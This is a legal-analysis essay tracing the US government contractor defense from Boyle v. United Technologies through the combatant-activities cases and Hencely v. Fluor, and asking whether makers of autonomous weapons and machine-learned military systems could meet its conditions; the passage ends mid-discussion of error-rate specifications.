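# The Government Contractor Defense of Boyle v. United Technologies and Liability for Military AI

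## What did Boyle v. United Technologies decide?

The government contractor defense is a rule of US federal law for companies that build military products to designs the government approved. It lets them defeat claims that the design was defective, even where state law would make them pay. Its present form comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch. Human Rights Watch and others now argue that this defense, together with a second one for harm done in combat, shields the manufacturers of autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention) from civil suits. How far they are right depends first on what the Court decided in *Boyle* and why.

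On April 27, 1983, a Marine Corps CH-53D helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. All four crew members survived the impact, and three got out, but the co-pilot, Lieutenant David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, which had built the helicopter, on two theories. The first was that Sikorsky had caused the crash by badly repairing the servo, a part of the flight controls that works like power steering. The second was that the co-pilot's escape hatch was badly designed, because it opened outward, so water pressure held it shut once the helicopter was submerged, and because other equipment blocked access to its handle. The jury awarded the family $725,000 in a general verdict, which did not show which theory the jury had accepted.

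In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corporation* (1986), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned the award. It rejected the repair claim under ordinary Virginia law. Investigators had found a chip of wire in the servo, but both Sikorsky and the Navy had worked on the part, and the family could not show whose work had let the chip in. The court rejected the hatch claim under a "military contractor defense" it had adopted the same day in another case. Sikorsky and the Navy had drawn up the specifications together, and the Navy had inspected and approved a mock-up of the cockpit, including the hatch and controls. The Navy accepted the finished helicopter in 1970.

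On June 27, 1988, the Supreme Court upheld the defense by five votes to four, in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, but it vacated the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back for clarification. Whether the facts satisfy the defense is a question for a jury. The appeals judges had left it unclear whether they thought no reasonable jury could side with the family or had weighed the evidence themselves, which would have been an error. Within six weeks, the Fourth Circuit held in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corporation* (1988) that no reasonable jury could have found for the family, and it directed the trial court to enter judgment for Sikorsky.

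### Why the family sued the manufacturer

Sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent, was an obstacle to suing the Navy, which had approved the hatch. Congress gave broad but incomplete consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the injured person can claim damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* describes the Act as making the government liable for torts much as a private person would be, subject to a list of exceptions. The combatant-activities exception covers claims arising from combat in time of war. The discretionary-function exception preserves immunity for officials' policy choices, even when an official abuses the discretion. Shipp (1989), in *Torts*, traces the classic reading of this second exception to a 1953 case over a cargo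 of fertilizer that exploded in the port of Texas City. The Supreme Court barred the victims' claims because the challenged decisions had been made at the planning level, not the operational one.

The Supreme Court itself added a further bar for service members. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), it decided three suits together, one over a soldier's death in a barracks fire and two over alleged negligence by army surgeons. It held that members of the armed forces cannot use the FTCA to sue over injuries incident to their service. Shipp lists the reasons: the relationship between soldier and government is distinctively federal, a separate system of veterans' benefits already pays compensation, and such suits would have soldiers challenging their superiors' orders in court. In 1977 the Court also held that a manufacturer that has to pay an injured service member cannot recover the money from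 the government.

According to Clark (2017), in *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption*, the father sued the manufacturer because the government and the officials who had approved the specifications were all immune. If the manufacturer was immune too, he had no one left to sue over the hatch.

The type of claim also matters. A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every unit has it. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan in one unit. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff alleges that the maker didn't tell users about a danger. The claim about the hatch concerned design, since every CH-53D built to those specifications had the same hatch.

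### A federal interest and a conflict

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme. To defeat a state-law claim on this ground, a defendant must ordinarily identify a statute in which Congress displaced the state rule, or a direct conflict between state and federal law. No statute protected Sikorsky, so Scalia relied on a different argument, and critics have challenged each step of it.

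Justice Scalia began from the premise that a few subjects involve "uniquely federal interests", and that judges may replace state law on these subjects with federal common law, which judges make themselves. The Supreme Court had already recognized two such subjects: the government's rights and duties under its own contracts, and the personal liability of federal officials for what they do on duty. Boyle's suit fell within neither, since the United States was not a party and Sikorsky was not an official. Scalia argued that the suit bordered on both, because Sikorsky's liability arose from performing a federal contract and because contractors, like officials, do the government's work.

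Scalia relied on *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away 95 acres of a family's land, and the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for carrying out the will of Congress under authority validly given. *Yearsley* involved a performance contract, for work done, but Scalia saw no reason to treat a procurement contract, for equipment supplied, differently. He also reasoned that if contractors were liable for the government's designs, they would either refuse to build them or charge more.

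A federal interest alone was not enough to displace state law. The state law also had to be in "significant conflict" with a federal policy, which Scalia illustrated with examples. If the government buys an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it, and state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can include the feature and still deliver the promised cooling. There is no conflict, so an injured person can sue. The helicopter was at the other extreme. Sikorsky could not comply with both the contract, which required one sort of escape mechanism, and Virginia law, which, as the family read it, required another.

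Even a contradiction of that sort is not always enough. Scalia imagined a procurement officer who orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outward. The manufacturer has delivered exactly what the contract required, but the government has no more significant an interest in that feature than a private buyer of the same model would. The result in these examples depends on whether the government itself chose the feature that caused the harm. The Supreme Court still read the case this way in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a decision about contractors in war zones, in which Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that suits over stock models, or over features the specifications did not address, would generally go ahead.

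### Which federal policy?

Scalia still had to name the policy with which Virginia law conflicted. The appeals courts had mostly named *Feres*, reasoning that contractors would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices and the government would end up paying for injuries from which *Feres* protects it. The Supreme Court rejected this basis as both too broad and too narrow. *Feres* bars every service-related claim against the government, so a contractor defense built on it would cover even the stock helicopter. And because *Feres* concerns only service members, such a defense could not stop a civilian from suing the maker of a fighter plane over engine noise. Scalia thought it plain that state tort law could not regulate the engines the Air Force orders, whoever the plaintiff was. The defense can therefore also defeat claims by civilians injured by a weapon.

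Scalia instead relied on the policy behind the discretionary-function exception. He wrote that choosing a design for military equipment is "assuredly a discretionary function", because officials must weigh technical, military and even social considerations, including how much safety to give up for combat effectiveness. A jury that holds the contractor liable for the design is second-guessing that judgment, and the contractor passes the cost on to the government through higher prices. Scalia saw little sense in shielding the government when it builds the equipment itself but not when it pays a company to build it.

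The FTCA does not itself cover contractors. Scalia used the exception as evidence of a federal policy, and then wrote a rule to protect the policy. State law cannot impose liability for a design defect in military equipment when:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications for it;
2. what the company delivered matched those specifications; and
3. the company told the government about any dangers in its use that the company knew of and the government did not.

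The first two conditions limit the defense to features that a government officer, not just the contractor, considered. The third is meant to keep contractors from withholding known risks. A supplier with immunity might otherwise keep quiet about a risk, because disclosure could lose it the contract and silence would bring no penalty, and the official would then choose without the most important information. Shipp notes that the contractor must prove all three conditions because this is an affirmative defense. Lyons (1989), in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*, points out that a duty to disclose only known dangers gives a company some reason not to look for them.

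The family had proposed a stricter test, which another appeals court had adopted in 1985. It would protect a contractor from liability only if the contractor had played at most a minimal part in the design, or if it had warned the government of the risks, described the alternatives the contractor could reasonably have known of, and received clear authority to go ahead anyway. The Supreme Court said this might be "a perfectly reasonable tort rule" but held that it did not fit the federal interest. The Court reasoned that officials can make a real policy judgment about a design that a company drew up, and that punishing companies for helping with design would discourage them from doing so.

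Scalia framed the rule for design defects, and courts have since disagreed about whether it covers other kinds of claims. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two trial-court rulings on manufacturing defects. In 1993, a federal judge in California extended the defense to the maker of a missile that had missed its target and killed six Marines in Kuwait, because the government was deeply involved in manufacturing. In 2013, a federal court in New Jersey denied the defense to the supplier of a faulty machine gun, reasoning that a production error is not a policy choice. The second ruling fits the logic of *Boyle* much better. Wright (2017) describes a 2017 Fourth Circuit decision that applied the defense to a failure-to-warn claim in an asbestos case.

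### The dissents

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justices Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun, objected above all that the Court was legislating. Contractors had lobbied for protection for years. Bills to limit their liability or to indemnify them had come before Congress repeatedly since 1979, and Congress had passed none of the ones he listed. Brennan also turned Scalia's own words on him. Two months earlier Scalia had written, for a unanimous Supreme Court, that there is no federal preemption "in vacuo", without a constitutional text or a statute to assert it. (Thomas quoted the same sentence in 2026, when the justices declined to extend *Boyle*.)

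Brennan argued that the builder in *Yearsley* had been "following, not formulating" the government's specifications, whereas Sikorsky had helped to write them. He also noted that if the helicopter had crashed three miles farther out, the family could have sued under the Death on the High Seas Act, a federal statute with no explicit contractor defense. A Virginia suit could hardly offend federal policy, he reasoned, when federal law allowed much the same suit. This is a reasonable objection, but it is weaker than it looks because several appeals courts had already applied the defense in high-seas cases, as Brennan conceded in a footnote. Scalia declined to decide whether the defense applied in such cases.

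Brennan's most lasting complaint was about the first condition. He warned that approval might amount to "no more than a rubber stamp" from an officer who never noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. The facts of the case support him only in part. The Navy had gone back and forth with Sikorsky over the specifications and had examined the cockpit mock-up, so its review was more than a formality. But the appeals judges cited no discussion of which way the hatch should open, and nothing to suggest that anyone in the Navy had given up a safer hatch for a military advantage. Brennan read the new defense as covering that situation, and he feared that it would spread beyond the military to any made-to-order product, from the space shuttle to mail trucks. At the time, The Christian Science Monitor's *Military contractors not liable for faulty equipment* reported a view that the ruling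 might protect Morton Thiokol, a shuttle contractor, after the *Challenger* disaster.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote a brief separate dissent. He argued that Congress was better equipped than judges to balance the efficiency of a huge government program against the rights of injured individuals. He did not say that a contractor defense would be bad policy.

### An immunity lent to private firms

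Later critics have taken up both complaints. Clark recounts the charge that Scalia, the Court's best-known advocate of sticking to enacted text, abandoned his own method in *Boyle*. Clark defends the result on a different ground, arguing that the Constitution itself displaces the state law in question. Others object to the substance of the defense, which commentators had long described as a "shared" form of the government's sovereign immunity, extended to companies that work for profit. Lyons thinks the defense is valid on the whole, but accepts that it inherits governmental immunity's disregard for fairness in the individual case, since one victim bears the harm from a government choice that benefits society.

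The majority replied that extending the government's immunity to contractors protects the government itself. It reasoned that a contractor facing liability would either refuse to build the government's design or raise its price, so the government would lose the equipment it wanted or pay the damages indirectly. Scalia offered no figures to support this, and Brennan called it speculation. Brennan added that the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect contractors who could pass on all their costs, while those who could not would have a reason to build safer helicopters, which would save the government money and lives. Lyons reports that the appeals court that wrote the stricter test also had doubts, because competitive bidding should keep a contractor from simply adding its liability costs to the price.

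The argument from cost would also justify protection that *Boyle* does not give. A company can pass on the cost of liability for manufacturing defects, or for badly designed stock models, just as easily, yet *Boyle* does not protect it in either case. The present justices also seem to give the argument little weight. The majority in *Hencely* observed that states may generally tax and regulate federal contractors like any other business, even where this indirectly burdens the government. The argument from choice is stronger. If officials decided, for reasons of their own, that a weapon should work in a certain way, a state jury should not overrule them by holding the manufacturer liable. But that argument is only as strong as the decision behind it, and it gives a company no claim to protection for a feature that no official considered.

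## When does combat bar a suit against a contractor?

David Boyle drowned during a training exercise, so the Supreme Court had no reason to consider the FTCA's combatant-activities exception. That exception preserves the government's immunity against claims arising from "the combatant activities of the military or naval forces" in time of war. By its terms it protects only the government, and the Act's definition of a federal agency excludes contractors. Lower courts extended the protection to contractors by analogy, reasoning that if the policy behind one FTCA exception could displace state law in *Boyle*, the policy behind another could too. The resulting defense was in one respect much broader than the government contractor defense, because most courts that applied it did not ask whether the government had approved the thing that caused the harm.

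### Iran Air 655

The closest precedent for military AI concerns Aegis, a computerized air-defense system that helps a ship's crew track and identify aircraft. On July 3, 1988, six days after the decision in *Boyle*, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, was in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was protecting oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. Minutes after the *Vincennes* fired on Iranian gunboats, its crew mistook a passenger jet, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently. They also sued General Electric, RCA and other companies involved in building Aegis, claiming that defects in its design had contributed to the mistake.

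In *Koohi v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both claims (Reinhardt 1992). Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court held that a "time of war" exists whenever the executive branch deliberately commits US forces to a significant series of hostile encounters with another nation's military. It also read "combatant activities" to include tracking and identifying an aircraft that seemed to threaten the ship, as well as firing on it. Using software to find targets for a human gunner would therefore probably count too.

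Reinhardt gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted to keep tort law out of combat. First, the threat of liability makes people cautious, and Congress did not want caution from sailors who might need to act boldly. Second, tort law compensates innocent victims, but war produces so many that it would make little sense to compensate only the few harmed by negligence. Third, tort law punishes, and few Americans would want to punish service members for protecting their own lives. The claim against the government failed for these reasons, and Reinhardt added that the result would be the same if the attack had been deliberate, and whether the missiles were "smart" or dumb.

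Only the second of these reasons applies easily to a manufacturer. An engineer who designs a radar display is not making life-or-death decisions under fire, and extra care in the design does not make a crew timid. For the Aegis companies, Reinhardt relied on a different argument. He accepted that they had no sovereign immunity of their own, but wrote that one purpose of the exception was to recognize that American forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people against whom they direct force in an authorized operation. Without such a duty there can be no negligence. The Navy may have bought Aegis partly to protect its own sailors, but not to protect the enemy or "persons associated with those forces", so its suppliers owed such people no duty either.

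The argument is harder to accept for airline passengers than for enemy pilots. Reinhardt tied the passengers to the fighting by pointing out that their plane had left an airport shared with the Iranian military, had flown near a combat zone and had not communicated its civilian status to the *Vincennes*. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld would have dismissed the case for other reasons, but he agreed that the companies owed no duty to the people their weapons might be fired at.

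The opinion cited *Boyle* but did not apply its conditions. Reinhardt did not ask who had chosen the features of Aegis that allegedly misled the crew, or whether the companies had known of a flaw without telling the Navy. Under his reasoning, a company that had hidden a defect from the Navy would still have won.

In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co*, Letts (1993) dismissed the suit over the missile that killed six Marines in Kuwait, on motions from the manufacturer and from the United States, which had joined the case. The judge relied on the combatant-activities exception as well as the government contractor defense. The absence of a duty to the enemy could not explain the result, because the victims were American. Nobody had meant to direct force at the Marines, and the Navy and Marine Corps buy missiles partly to keep their own people alive, so extending the exception to their deaths needed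 a better justification than *Koohi* supplied. The ruling came from a trial court and binds no other court.

### From weapons to services

Contractors' protection from suit grew most in cases about services. Iraqis formerly held at Abu Ghraib, the US military prison near Baghdad, sued two contractors over abuse there. Titan had supplied interpreters, and CACI had supplied interrogators. The trial judge ruled for Titan but allowed the claims against CACI to continue. In September 2009 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for both companies (FindLaw, *Saleh v. Titan Corp*, 2009).

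Writing for the majority, Silberman (2009) held that if a service contractor is integrated into combat activities over which the military keeps command authority, federal law preempts any tort claim that arises from the contractor's part in those activities. He departed from *Boyle* in what he counted as a conflict. He thought it mattered little in war whether a company could obey both its contract and state law, because the policy behind the exception was to keep state tort law off the battlefield altogether. Any state tort claim therefore conflicted with that policy, whatever the contractor had done.

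Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that the contracts resembled the one for Scalia's air conditioner, not the one for the helicopter. Nobody claimed that the government had required or authorized the abuse, and *Boyle* did not protect a contractor who violated federal policy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can Iraqi Nationals Sue Defense Contractors for Abu Ghraib Abuses?* notes that Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, cast the second vote for the majority. According to SCOTUSblog's *Saleh v. Titan Corp*, the Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2011.

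In 2014 the Fourth Circuit adopted Silberman's test in litigation against the contractor KBR. Service members and others had sued, blaming their illnesses on waste that KBR burned in open pits on bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. The court described the federal interest a little more narrowly, as keeping states from regulating "the military's battlefield conduct and decisions", but it did not change the test. Lawyers call this rule battlefield preemption.

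The Second Circuit took a narrower view in *Badilla v. Midwest Air Traffic Control* (2021), a suit by families of people who died in a plane crash near Kabul against the company that ran air traffic control. Under *Badilla*, a contractor must show that one can reasonably regard the action as "the military's own conduct or decision" and that state law would conflict with that decision. A contractor that made its own mistake in the middle of a war would lose under this rule but win under the Fourth Circuit's.

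### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, wearing a suicide vest, walked toward the start of a five-kilometer race at Bagram Airfield, then the largest US base in Afghanistan. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated the bomb. It killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, whose fractured skull and brain injuries have left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented "a far greater tragedy".

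Nayeb was a Taliban operative who worked on the base. The military's Afghan First policy, meant to support the local economy, required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. Officers vetted Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway. A subcontractor of Fluor, an American engineering and logistics company, then hired him to work in a vehicle yard. Fluor's contract made it responsible for supervising such workers, and base rules required it to escort them and keep them in "constant view" everywhere except at their work sites.

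The Army's investigators held Fluor primarily responsible. Its supervisors did not know which of them was in charge of Nayeb. He slept at work and disappeared from his post. Either was grounds for dismissal, but Fluor failed to discipline him adequately. He checked out tools that his job did not require and used them to build the bomb on the base. Fluor was supposed to escort him to the exit at the end of a shift, but it relied on a sign-out sheet that another Afghan employee kept. On the day of the attack, he went unnoticed for nearly an hour.

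Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor in South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are located, for negligent supervision, negligent retention of an employee and negligent entrustment of tools. The trial court and the Fourth Circuit ruled for the company under battlefield preemption. The executive branch also sided with Fluor, arguing in its Supreme Court brief, United States (2025), that state law conflicts with federal interests in these cases even when the plaintiff accuses the contractor of breaking its contract.

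### Why Fluor lost

On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, began by noting that no statute or constitutional provision expressly barred Hencely's suit. The Court had established long before that the FTCA does not cover suits against contractors, so *Boyle* was the only remaining possible basis for barring the suit.

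Thomas noted that *Boyle* "does not squarely govern", since it concerned a procurement contract and Fluor had a performance contract. He did not rest the decision on that distinction, and could hardly have done so, because Scalia had seen no basis for it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* dismisses the distinction as irrelevant for the same reason. Thomas relied on the reasoning of *Boyle*, which he read as protecting a contractor when the government has directed it to do the very thing over which the plaintiff is suing. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised or give him tools he did not need, and its rules required the opposite. A company could therefore follow both the Army's instructions and South Carolina law. Thomas adopted Garland's comparison with the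 air conditioner and quoted his dissent repeatedly.

Thomas then reasoned that the combatant-activities exception protects the military's decision-making, because it refers to the combatant activities *of the military*. He quoted the *Badilla* test with approval, writing that "even assuming" an interest in battlefield decisions can displace state law, there is no significant conflict unless the action is the military's own. The Court has therefore still not held that the exception protects contractors at all, but it has held that any protection is limited to actions that are the military's own.

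Thomas added that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to. One statute shields employees of certain federally funded health centers from lawsuits, and another does the same for contractors in the atomic weapons testing program. A third, the Defense Base Act, sends injury claims by contractors' own employees to an administrative process but has no similar provision for soldiers' claims. The Defense Department had also warned companies in 2008 not to expect to escape responsibility for their own actions by invoking the government's sovereignty.

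Fluor's last argument was that the Constitution itself bars such suits because it gives Congress and the president the power to wage war. Thomas answered that the Supreme Court had held military officers liable for wrongs committed in wartime, so the Constitution could hardly give companies blanket immunity. In 1804 the Court held a naval captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, although he had acted on orders from the secretary of the navy, because the orders went beyond what Congress had authorized. In 1852 it upheld a judgment against a colonel who had taken an American merchant's goods during the war with Mexico.

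### The dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, thought the constitutional argument was enough in this case and did not defend battlefield preemption. The Constitution gives the federal government the power to wage war and forbids states to engage in war unless they are invaded or in imminent danger. In his view, state tort law therefore cannot apply when it substantially interferes with how the government fights.

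Alito relied mainly on what the trial would involve. Fluor had said it would blame the military, which had cleared a former Taliban member to work on a base that insurgents had attacked repeatedly. Its lawyers might demand secret documents about security and cross-examine commanders, and jurors might end up judging whether Afghan First had been worth the risk. Because the military is immune, South Carolina law could make Fluor pay for the military's share of the fault as well as its own. And since the injury happened in Afghanistan, the court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, and Alito doubted that American judges could determine what that law was.

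Alito's concern about the trial is serious, but it would support preemption in too many cases. The majority noted that the Fourth Circuit itself had found no need to evaluate military judgments to resolve Hencely's claims. Those judgments would come up because Fluor wanted to raise them, and if that were enough for preemption, any contractor could obtain immunity by promising to blame the army. The concern has more force where the plaintiff cannot make out a case without challenging a military choice, as will be true of some suits over weapons.

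### After the ruling

The U.S. Supreme Court's judgment in *Winston T. Hencely v. Fluor Corporation, et al* (2026) sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit for further proceedings. The majority had only assumed, as the Fourth Circuit had, that Fluor acted against instructions, so Hencely must still prove his case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), published in August, concludes that the ruling also overturns the versions of the rule used in the D.C. and Third Circuits. It cites no lower-court decision applying the new standard. It notes that Congress could restore the broader protection or exclude contractors from the exception entirely.

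The former prisoners of Abu Ghraib gained little from the change. Isenberg (2026) reports in *$42 Million Abu Ghraib Jury Verdict Is Overturned on Appeal* that in August the Fourth Circuit ordered the dismissal of a later suit, *Al Shimari v. CACI*, because of a different Supreme Court ruling, which concerned the right of foreigners to sue.

Lawyers for contractors disagree about how much has changed. Miller & Chevalier call the new standard vague and unworkable, because the military relies on contractors for nearly everything and does not always tell them how to do the work. The firm advises companies to collect evidence that the government approved their methods. Robert Wagman, a lawyer at Bracewell, thinks the decision "does not change anything", because contractors can still invoke immunity in certain cases (Bracewell 2026). His reading is hard to reconcile with the Fourth Circuit's old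 rule, under which Fluor won even on the assumption that it had disobeyed the Army.

### What is left of *Koohi*?

*Koohi*'s protection of the government is safe because it rests on the words of the statute. Its protection of manufacturers is in doubt after *Hencely*, although the majority there never mentioned *Koohi*. Fluor, the contractor in *Hencely*, sold services and had allegedly broken its instructions, whereas the Aegis companies in *Koohi* sold equipment, and nobody found that they had departed from the Navy's orders. A court in California could therefore reasonably conclude that *Hencely* did not decide suits over weapon design, and could continue to follow *Koohi*.

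But it would have to explain why. Reinhardt used a purpose he found behind the exception to cancel a state-law duty, which is close to what Thomas criticized the Fourth Circuit for doing. *Koohi* also fits poorly with *Boyle*. If both are good law, the maker of a stock model can be sued when the product kills someone in training but is immune when it kills someone in combat, even though the military had no more to do with the design in the second case.

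Most suits over autonomous weapons would also raise the question of whether the strike was "the military's own conduct or decision." Suppose the Army sends an autonomous drone to destroy armored vehicles in a certain area, and the drone's software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier and strikes it.

The manufacturer has a good argument that it is. Officers chose to use force and chose the place, time, kind of target and weapon. Unlike Fluor, which had supervisors at Bagram, the manufacturer had no employees on the battlefield. Armed forces have long fired missiles that steer themselves in the last seconds of flight, and when one homes in on the wrong ship, the strike is still the navy's act. The most important setting in such software, the confidence level it requires before firing, is also a military judgment, because a higher level will spare more ambulances but miss more troop carriers.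 A jury that found the drone too aggressive could be overruling the Army on the kind of judgment that the exception exists to protect.

The victims would reply that they are suing over how the company built and tested its software, perhaps years earlier and far from any war. The Army decided to attack troop carriers, and no soldier decided to attack an ambulance. If the contract called for software that could tell the two apart, the strike went against the Army's instructions, much as Nayeb's unsupervised walk did, and a state-law duty to build the software competently would require only what the Army also wanted. Reinhardt's remark about smart and dumb missiles does not help the company, because it concerned the government's immunity, not the manufacturers'. In *Koohi*, a human crew looked at the information from Aegis and decided to fire. With an autonomous weapon, no person makes that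 decision, so the clearest reason for attributing the error to the military is gone.

No court has ruled on the question. Under the *Badilla* test, the victims seem to have the stronger case where the government specified only a result and the software failed to deliver it. The company's position is much stronger if officers knew from the test results how often the drone confused ambulances with troop carriers and sent it out anyway, because the military then decided to accept that risk.

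## Would a military AI system meet the Boyle conditions?

*Mind the Gap* (2015), which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote to argue for an international ban on autonomous weapons, makes a careful early case that the makers of these weapons are immune. It argues that the weapons would be complex and adapted to particular situations, so armed forces would "almost certainly" help to design them, and manufacturers "would likely escape liability" under *Boyle*. For harm done in combat, it also relies on *Koohi* and *Bentzlin*, but *Hencely* has since weakened that part of the argument.

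The claim came with exceptions. A manufacturer could still lose if officials had merely rubber-stamped its design or bought a standard product off the shelf, if the weapon departed from its specifications, or if the company had deliberately kept a known risk from the government. (*Boyle* itself does not say "deliberately". It requires a warning, so a company that simply forgot to pass on what it knew would lose too.)

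Koesters and Lemons, two lawyers at Baker Donelson, are less sure that the defense will hold. In *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, they agree that it gives contractors "meaningful protection", but they expect a lot of litigation over AI because each condition is harder to meet. Specifications for AI tend to describe what a system should do rather than how, conformity to them is a matter of probability, and the company usually understands the ways the system can fail better than the military does. They make this argument in a single paragraph and cite no cases on these points, but there is plenty of case law to test it against. Neither side disputes what *Boyle* requires. They differ mainly over how armed forces will buy software, which *Mind the Gap* was forecasting in 2015.

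### Did an official approve the design?

Five Navy divers died aboard the submarine USS *Grayback* in January 1982 while draining a flooded diving chamber. A ventilation valve was not fully open, and a vacuum formed. The Navy's 339-page concept document for the submarine's conversion included two pages and a diagram on the chamber. General Dynamics turned these into 71 pages of working drawings, and a government employee signed each one in a box marked "approved". The company still lost in the Fifth Circuit in *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp* (1989). The Navy had never conducted a formal safety review of the diving system and had left the safety features in question to the company.

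The Ninth Circuit's *Snell v. Bell Helicopter Textron Inc* (1997) followed *Trevino* in holding that approval requires "more than a rubber stamp", and applied the rule to a single part. Government specialists had reviewed a Marine Corps helicopter's specification line by line and signed every drawing. But the families of three people killed in a crash blamed the drive shaft and its mounts, for which the specification required only a "suitable vibration isolator". The Bell official who had attended all the design meetings testified that nobody had discussed the mounts with the government. A jury could therefore reject the defense even if officials had studied the rest of the aircraft thoroughly.

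A contractor can also lose the defense when requirements name a result but leave the method open. After Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans residents sued an Army Corps of Engineers contractor over flood damage. The Fifth Circuit denied the company immunity in 2010 because the Corps had given only general instructions on compaction and had left the method to the contractor. A contract for software that must "detect armored vehicles reliably" has the same weakness.

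Machine learning makes a military system harder to check than a helicopter. To build a program that can tell a tank from a truck, engineers show it many labeled images instead of writing rules, and a training process adjusts millions of numbers inside it until its answers match the labels. Neither officials nor developers can check the resulting rule the way an engineer checks a drawing.

The nearest precedent on software is *Getz v. Boeing* (2011). An Army Chinook helicopter crashed in Afghanistan in February 2007 after one of its engines shut down in snow and ice, killing eight service members and severely injuring fourteen. Army investigators suspected the computer that controlled the fuel flow. A second investigation, mostly by the manufacturers, attributed the shutdown to water and ice in the engine and suggested that an automatic relight feature might have prevented it. The Ninth Circuit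 ruled for the companies on both theories. The specification explicitly stated that the engine had no continuous ignition, and the Army knew about automatic relighting and chose not to include it. The Army had also received diagrams, fault-monitoring procedures and troubleshooting algorithms for the computer. Its engineers had discussed the software design in regular meetings and had once rejected the specification for the control system. The court found this involvement sufficient even though the contract left the details of implementation to the designer.

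So software can qualify, but the Army's engineers in *Getz* could read what they were approving. The makers of a learned model would have to argue that officials approved its behavior indirectly, by reviewing the training images, the labeling instructions, the way the training process scored mistakes, and the test results. A later suit over a Marine Corps Osprey offers some support for that argument. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* recounts that the manufacturers relied on specifications approved by the Navy's aviation command. The plaintiffs answered that the government should have had to approve the effects of a particular kind of sand on the filter meant to keep sand out of the engines. The court disagreed, because a contractor need not get consent for every possible defect.

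Much would then depend on how a judge describes the feature at issue. A thorough review of the model may be enough if the feature is "the recognition model", but if it is "the model's tendency to confuse ambulances with troop carriers", the company needs evidence that some official considered that tendency. *Snell* supports the narrower description, since the court there asked about the mounts rather than the helicopter. But a drive-shaft mount is a part that someone designed, whereas a tendency to confuse two vehicles is closer to the unforeseen effect of sand on a filter. A company that showed officials its training data and its errors on each type of vehicle would have a good case under either description, while one that supplied only an overall accuracy figure would not.

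### Products that existed before the contract

Many military AI systems begin as commercial products, which *Mind the Gap* treated as an exception. The most instructive case is about a two-ended earplug that Aearo, which 3M later bought, sold to the armed forces. One end blocked steady noise, and the other was meant to block gunfire while letting speech through. In 1999 the Army's hearing specialist told Aearo that its samples were too long for the standard carrying case and got in the way of the helmet's chinstrap. Aearo chose how to shorten the plug and sent new samples, which the specialist found acceptable. Aearo never showed the Army its design drawings.

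When users sued, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, in *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* (2020), rejected the government contractor defense before trial. Judge Casey Rodgers held that accepting a sample is not the same as approving a design. The specialist had said what the plug had to fit, but Aearo had worked out the design. Rodgers also reasoned, more radically, that because Aearo had designed the plug without a government contract for the work, the suit did not involve the "uniquely federal interests" on which *Boyle* depends. Under that reasoning, a developer that licenses a finished model to the Army would lose the defense before a court reached the three conditions. This is one trial court's ruling, though, and Rodgers admitted to having "wrestled" with the point.

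A contractor can sometimes use the defense even if its product began as a commercial one. The engine controls in *Getz* resembled a system that Britain's Royal Air Force already had. In *Brinson v. Raytheon*, a case about an Air Force training plane, the contractor had designed and patented the faulty rudder device by itself, but the Air Force had the drawings, reviewed them and took part in installing the device. When some of the device's rods were later found to bend, the Air Force ordered identical replacements, which the court treated as an informed choice to accept the problem. Michael Lyons argued in *Reasonably Precise Specifications and the Military Contractor Defense* (2010) that the court had misapplied *Boyle*. If *Brinson* was decided correctly, the maker of a commercial AI model could gain protection after delivery if the military logged the model's mistakes, studied them and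 ordered more copies.

### Can an error rate be a specification?

If officials approved a particular model, checking whether the company delivered it is easier than with a helicopter, because they can compare the delivered file with the approved one and see whether the two are identical. Koesters and Lemons are right that performance is probabilistic, but this matters less for conformity than they suggest. Conformity is harder to check when the contract specifies only a performance rate.

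Suppose the contract requires a program to find 95 percent of armored vehicles, and in an acceptance test it finds 192 of 200, or 96 percent. The program passes, but because the test is so small, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92 to 98 percent. The rate may also fall sharply if the test took place in a desert and the war is in a city. A single missed vehicle does not show that the program violates the specification, since the contract allows it to miss one in twenty.

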